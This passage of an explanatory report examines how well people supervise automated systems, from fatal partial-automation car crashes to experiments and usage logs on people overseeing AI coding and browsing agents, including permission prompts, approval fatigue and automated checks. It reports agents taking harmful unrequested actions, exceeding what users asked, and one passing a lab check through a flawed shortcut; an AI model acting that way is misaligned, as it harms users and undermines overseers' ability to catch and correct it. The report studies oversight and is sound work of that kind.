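| Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | An Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road | Looking at a phone, while employed to watch the road |

The Williston crash was the first fatal crash in the United States involving partial automation. Both Teslas measured drivers' attention only by the force on the steering wheel. Ford's camera was an improvement, but it did not detect the drivers' distraction in the last five seconds before each of the two BlueCruise crashes.

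In Tempe, Uber was testing a self-driving car with a safety operator there to take over if needed. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. The operator received a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Paying and training someone to watch did not prevent the crash, and Uber rarely checked recordings of its operators to see whether they were watching.

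Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, says that overreliance on automation played a role in every partial-automation crash she lists, from Williston onwards. She adds in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids automatic lane-centring because "I will get distracted." That choice fits the track results, in which drivers who kept steering all avoided the obstacle.

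However, phone records or eye-tracking data support the NTSB's findings of overreliance in only some cases. In others, investigators inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. A driver who did not respond may have been watching the road and trusting the car to act, as in the Volvo experiment.

### When the driver's input does the harm

Supervisors can also cause a crash by overriding a system. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged it, but data from the car show that he then overrode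 it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

It is unclear why he did so. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. He may have given the input unintentionally while unconscious, or he may have been impatient with the software and used a control that exists so that drivers can correct it.

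Always letting the human override the system is not a complete safeguard. A car could block full acceleration on a street with a 30 mph limit, but the same rule might stop a driver from accelerating out of danger. The case also shows why investigators need recordings. The driver correctly said the system was on, but that gave the wrong impression of what had made the car accelerate.

### Teslas stopped in live lanes

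In San Antonio, a car with its automation engaged hit a stationary vehicle, while in two later crashes the automated car was itself stationary. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises findings by the news site Electrek, which matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. On 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was engaged and the cars were at 0 mph.

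Tesla redacted the crash descriptions and software versions from the public reports as confidential business information, so nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for something that was not there, or the drivers may have stopped responding to alerts, which causes some Level 2 systems to stop the car. BlueCruise, for example, slows to about 6 mph if it detects lane markings and no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if it cannot detect the markings. Stopping protects an unresponsive driver from hitting something ahead, but on a fast road another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

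### What crash reports leave out

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine manufacturers had filed fewer than ten each.

A company that detects more of its crashes looks worse in these numbers, so they do not show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, data that cars send wirelessly to the manufacturer. Ford's telematics did not report whether the airbags had deployed, so Ford often learned about crashes in other ways. It discovered the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

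The reports also omit how many miles people drove with the system on. Tesla filed about 70 times as many reports as Ford, but if its customers drove 70 times as many such miles, the reported crash rates would be equal. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to collect this mileage. In 2026 the NTSB closed that request as not acceptably fulfilled, and its new recommendations do not ask for mileage. Without mileage data, even complete crash reports could not show whether partial automation is safer than driving by hand.

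Details of individual crashes are often missing too. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, it saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved. Without Ford's help to read the data, investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on. European rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. US rules require no such record, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring one.

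Detailed investigations fill some of these gaps, but they are rare. AP counts 46 special NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology in about ten years. One well-documented crash is still enough to show a fault such as the 0.2-second reset.

### The argument over blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes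 over the design of the systems they were using.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety planning and its failure to guard against operator complacency.

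Manufacturers reply that the driver agreed to supervise and remains responsible. Tesla says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. Ford's manual tells BlueCruise users to keep their eyes on the road at all times. There is a good argument for this position. Excusing drivers would weaken their reason to pay attention, and other people avoided the same stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A driver who is drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit can fairly be blamed for a crash, even when the software is on.

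But holding the driver responsible does not clear the manufacturer. The San Antonio driver had time to see the Honda but chose to look at a screen. Ford had selected a timer that a 0.2-second glance could reset, even though decades of research had shown that people do this task badly. A more attentive driver or a better timer might have prevented the crash, but only the timer can be changed in every new car at once. Elish's view is strongest when a supervisor receives no usable warning and has too little time to act, because that person has a duty to prevent the harm but no means of doing so.

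Settling such disputes also depends on who holds the evidence. In June 2026, a Tesla executive announced that the Texas driver had fully pressed the accelerator, weeks before the NTSB confirmed it. Tesla withheld its account of the Florida and Arizona crashes. As long as manufacturers control most of the data, they can quickly clear a system that was not at fault, but a driver or bereaved family may be unable to show that a system caused a crash.

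## Controlled experiments with people supervising AI agents

In an experiment with an AI agent, researchers know where the agent's work is wrong and can record whether the supervisor finds the error, whereas crash investigators have to work out afterwards what a driver could have noticed. Researchers have tested people who review an agent's code, approve its commands, watch it browse the web and check its finished answers.

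### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. In one, the agent had to write code that added up each member's charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They also had to run a set of automatic checks, and could move on only once the code passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

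Each participant received three kinds of output, twice each:

| Agent's code | Automatic checks | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was no problem |
| Silently flawed | Pass | Reading the code closely or testing the right case |
| Visibly flawed | Fail | A comment shown with the failed checks |

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Visible failures have no comparable rate because participants could not continue until the checks passed.

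How often people fixed a defect depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The 39% average covers only these six defects and may not hold for other silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

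Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the required checks, but often it could not have revealed the defect:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received silently flawed code | 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
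| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path.

In the refund task, a general check was not enough. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed it. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong with it.

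In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

### Signs that a supervisor has missed something

Participants were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they found it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

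Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Their average rating was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and their ratings were 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

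Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, so looking for longer may not have helped the others. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of the heart or breathing measures distinguished good supervision from bad. People's eyes settled on new points less often in tasks where they fixed the defect, but this pattern reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own misses. A driver monitoring system can detect someone looking at a phone, but gaze direction may not reveal that a developer has missed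 a defect, because the developer may be looking straight at the faulty line.

### After a visible failure

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%) in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking but were better at recognising what the results meant. Their confidence barely changed. The improvement may have come from feedback, practice or both, because everyone had both.

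A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). This would fit the earlier finding that people watch a machine more closely when its reliability varies, and suggests that a single success could restore their trust.

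The evidence for this effect is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). The difference between the two sequences remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they still describe the result as suggestive.

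### Silent failures in code and on the road

The pattern resembles the results of the Volvo experiments, in which 28% of drivers hit an obstacle when the car gave no warning, but none did after a take-over request. In both settings, people acted when the system signalled a failure but often missed failures it did not signal. The percentages are not comparable, because an inflatable car in the lane is much easier to recognise as a problem than a missing subtraction.

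Trust seems to have played a similar role for drivers and programmers. Most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. One programmer said of the example tests and the automatic checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

The drivers had about two seconds to respond, while the programmers had no time limit and chose when to stop checking. Giving people more time to supervise an agent therefore helps only if they have a reason to use it.

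### Approving commands one at a time

When a permission prompt appears, the supervisor knows that an action is about to happen but may not realize that it is dangerous. Anthropic tested whether people notice the danger by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

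Testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the software check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so these testers would have been a poor backup.

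The study also provides the most direct experimental evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people approve prompts by habit after many harmless ones. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If it was not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

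Early in the session, testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. They had little reason to be careful because the project was artificial and nothing of their own was at stake. Real developers may do better, especially with commands that could damage their own files.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it made the automated check the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the automated check's advantage came from being better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones and how much came from blocking more readily. The gap is so large that people probably performed badly, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate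 for developers at work.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they still often approved some kinds of action without close review.

People blocked far more in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went too far.

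Several differences could explain the better result. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. The session lasted about 11 minutes. The prompts described each action in plain language, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

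The two experiments also asked people to judge different things. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were ones that a user might welcome, so approving them was hardly a failure of attention. For example, 88% of those who had to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts:

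| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person for approval, so they made up 70% of the prompts, but people approved nearly half of these actions. So filtering out harmless prompts is not enough to make people refuse the others.

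The rules let people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some people to this group later and not at random, and the difference between this group and the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those who had blocked the least.

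### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

A supervisor watching an agent browse has to check both the agent and the website. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 imitation shops, social networks and video sites. Each site contained one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make.

The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Each result below comes from about 11 people.

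| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to share information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when doing the task themselves in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. This does not show that people notice more by watching than by doing, because Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself in an earlier part of the study. It stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the five in the table. Supervisors did worst on those five and avoided the other 11 at least 90% of the time.

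Supervisors also often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them even when they had not identified the manipulation, but in real use it would also leave the task unfinished.

People reported noticing dark patterns slightly less often when they supervised the agent. They said they had seen none in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then realised on returning to the site that they might be too small.

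The display added to participants' work. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and the web page in another, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One, for example, assumed it had picked the cheapest product but could not tell from the screen. Working out the agent's reasons leaves people with less attention for the website.

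### Reviewing a record of finished work

Many agents produce a *trace*, a record of their steps in text and screenshots, which people can use to check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

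The first study used the existing display, which lists every step with occasional summaries. Participants ran three tasks at once, including one to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Several people complained that the list of steps was long and repetitive.

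The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written answer with citations linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether each answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
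|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Answer with citations | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because "find the ticket prices" is a sensible step even if the agent finds the wrong ones. The specification directs attention to whether the answer meets the requirements. However, each display was used with different tasks, so the tasks shown with the specification may have been easier to judge.

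The third study tested a more developed version of the specification on 12 new people. Clicking a requirement or assumption took them to highlighted evidence in the trace. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary trace | Specification with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
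| Time taken when the person spotted an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when the person missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new one, which accounts for all of the small gain in accuracy.

The new interface made successful checks faster, but it also made people more certain when they were wrong. Its green ticks may be one reason for this misplaced certainty. The researchers marked a requirement as complete if the agent's trace recorded it as complete, even when the agent had not completed it, so a participant could see a green tick beside a requirement that the answer failed to meet. All these estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they provide no evidence that the interface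 improved error detection.

### Checking before and during the work

Reviewing an agent's plan lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent worked well when its plan was good and people took part where necessary as it carried out the plan. But plans that merely seemed plausible could lead people to trust the agent when they should not.

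Reviewing a plan also cannot catch errors that arise only when the agent carries it out. The aquarium agent could have shown a good plan to look up every ticket price, because the problem arose only when it failed to find one of them. Anthropic reports that in real use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that they consider plans more actively, but not that they reject the right ones.

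Checkpoints during the task can catch errors of this kind before the agent builds on them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested them with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition, people checked only the finished result. In the other, the agent also paused at points chosen by a mathematical model to minimise the expected time:

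expected time = time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to redo the work)

In the shopping task, each step had an 87.5% chance of being correct, so the chance of completing all eight correctly was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the person checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 8, checking after step 4 only adds the time needed to check.

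The results followed this pattern. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not whether people found more errors. Most participants believed that the checkpoints reduced errors, but people's impressions were unreliable in the other experiments. Checkpoints give the person less work to review at once, and each check took 38% less time than when people checked only at the end. They may not help with a defect like the missing refunds, because a person can inspect the right step and still see nothing wrong.

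### Which designs help people find errors

Most of these designs made supervision faster or more comfortable, but few clearly helped people find errors:

| Design | Effect on finding errors | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks with an explanation | Participants had to fix the failure before continuing | May make people more careful on the next task |
| Results shown after a round of tasks | Silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, partly perhaps through practice | Confidence barely changed |
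| Plan review | Depends on people recognising a bad plan | Plausible plans can create misplaced trust |
| Specification | Best of three summaries, but on different tasks | Slowest of the three |
| Specification with linked evidence | No improvement | Faster when people found errors, more confident when they missed them |
| Checkpoints | Not measured | 13.5% less time, and most people preferred them |
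| Rules set in advance | Fewer unrequested actions blocked | Fewer prompts, with people still feeling in control |

The evidence is strongest for failure signals, but they work only for errors that a test can detect. All the silent defects in the coding experiment had passed the automatic checks. More tests would expose some of these defects, but someone would first have to think of the right cases to test. When code passed the added tests, people could also be wrongly reassured about errors that the tests missed.

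Highlighted evidence is the clearest example of a design that raised people's confidence without improving their detection of errors. Designers should therefore measure how many planted errors people find, as well as how satisfied or confident they feel.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could show which requirements no test has covered. That would address the most common problem in their experiment, which was that participants never checked a task-specific risk in 31 of the 71 tasks. They have not tested the idea, and people would still need to know how to test the requirements listed.

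## Usage records, interviews and incident reports on AI agents

Outside experiments, nobody can count the errors that supervisors miss. The evidence from real work consists of logs showing how often people approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions, interviews about how they check its output, and published reports of cases that went wrong.

### Approving less and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, the program asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it run without manual approval.

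| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The first row shows the share of sessions and the second the share of turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). At that length, a new user interrupts about once in five sessions and an experienced one about once in three.

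Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable interpretation is that people switch off the approval prompts because they find them tedious, no longer see most of what the agent does, and interrupt more often for reasons that have little to do with catching errors.

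The reasons for interrupting give some support to both. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, as an attentive supervisor would. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The change of mode alone could also explain the whole increase. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they do not, and that sessions are equally long in both modes. As automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall rate rises from 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) to 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%), even though nobody has become more alert. The gap between 1% and 21% is implausibly large, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which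 need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but they are not in Anthropic's article.

Even those rates would not show how well people supervise. Interrupting 9% of turns is excellent if the agent goes wrong in 10% of them, but poor if it goes wrong in 30%. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign that people needed to intervene less, and the rise among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be taken as a good sign, neither can establish that supervision is working.

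People correct agents far more often after a turn than during one. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' coding sessions, people interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of Claude Code's turns, depending on how they were using it. They corrected the agent after it had stopped for about 46% of prompts. Correcting an agent after it stops is adequate when it has written a wrong line of code, but too late when it has deleted a database.

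An agent can also stop and ask for help, which is the closest equivalent to a take-over request. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, however, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. An agent can ask only about things it is unsure of, so when it is confidently wrong, it carries on without warning the user.

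### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and concluded that many people were clicking through them by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish it. If one requested action in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99. To judge the reviewers, one would need to know how many of the approved actions they should have refused.

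The contrast with plans, of which users rejected 39%, is more informative. A plan is in plain language and concerns decisions that people want to make themselves. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for its June report, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. At a permission prompt, they have to judge a decision about how to do the work, which they have mostly left to the agent. However, many people who reject a plan may simply prefer another approach.

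Many actions never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Some of these rules were very broad. A rule that approves everything run through Python, for example, in practice approves any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The 97% figure covers only the actions that users had not already exempted. If the least patient users were also the first to switch prompts off, the remaining prompts went to users who were more careful than average.

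People stop reading partly because there is so much to read. In the sessions covered by the June report, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much would take ten minutes at 238 words a minute, yet half of all turns end within about 45 seconds. Users whom Claude rated as experts received 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices, so the users best able to judge the work also had the most to check.

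All these figures come from before 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated checks the default. Users now see fewer prompts, and nobody has published comparable figures on how they respond to the prompts that remain.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that used manual approval with harm in those that used automated checks. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety system, and came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

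In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something harmful, at severity 7 or above, that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was 2.4% with automated checks, and it was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two methods were equally safe. Suppose each method had 100,000 sessions, of which 50 involved serious harm. If the safety system flagged 800 of the manual sessions and 2,100 of the others, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic has not published how often the system flagged each kind of session.

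Users also chose for themselves between manual approval and automated checks. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so those who follow this advice will have more opportunities for serious harm in their manual sessions. The grading is also uncertain, because a model may misjudge what a user wanted. The result is consistent with Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. By itself, the result is better evidence that serious harm gets past manual approval than that automated checks reduce such harm by more than half.

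### How developers say they supervise

Logs record clicks but not what people were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. They identified four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Set limits before giving the agent a task, such as files it must never delete | The agent does not always follow instructions |
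| Co-planning | Agree on a plan with the agent and divide the task into small parts | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | Read the log of actions and stop the agent if necessary | An agent that has gone wrong is hard to put right midway |
| Post hoc review | Read the finished code and test it | The code is unfamiliar, and each correction requires another review |

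The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning as it worked. This conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which experienced users watch and step in. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, a few months before the sessions Anthropic analysed, and these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished before there was much to watch. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An interruption in the logs may therefore mean that the user abandoned an attempt rather than corrected it.

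Developers did most of their checking afterwards and used four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

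Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but the shortcuts let errors through in the experiments. All the silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the tests, and people in the study of agent traces accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Some developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

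Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers' employers could afford generous use of the tools. Interviews also cannot show how many errors people missed, since those people do not know about them.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Samir Passi, a co-author of the interview study, also studied agents in a computational biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the laboratory's scientists tested agents on ordinary research tasks.

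In one task, an agent had to work out how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent instead used one fly with a large amount of data to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. If the fly had been faster or slower, the same method would have given a wrong answer, and the file would have looked just as tidy.

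Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. The lead researcher checked such labels with a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The check takes seconds and exposes many mistakes, but the researcher described one it would miss. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look right.

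Passi and Singh argue from such cases that a person can intervene usefully only if they also know what the agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Showing people more information does not by itself solve the problem. In one system they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

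The scientists were experts looking for mistakes in tasks they had designed themselves. Someone who wanted only the result would have less reason to question a plausible number, so errors like these are probably harder to catch in ordinary use.

### Published incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents in which an AI system failed in its dealings with people. They began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched these for agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 cases against the original news reports and excluded 255 that lacked a real agent, actual harm, or a failure between the agent and people.

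Their definition of an agent is broader than the one used here and includes chatbots, voice assistants and even Tesla's Autopilot in the Williston crash. They therefore divided the incidents by the AI's level of autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the AI took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched.

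One incident could involve several of the 12 kinds of failure they identified. Four of these concern detecting, stopping and repairing errors:

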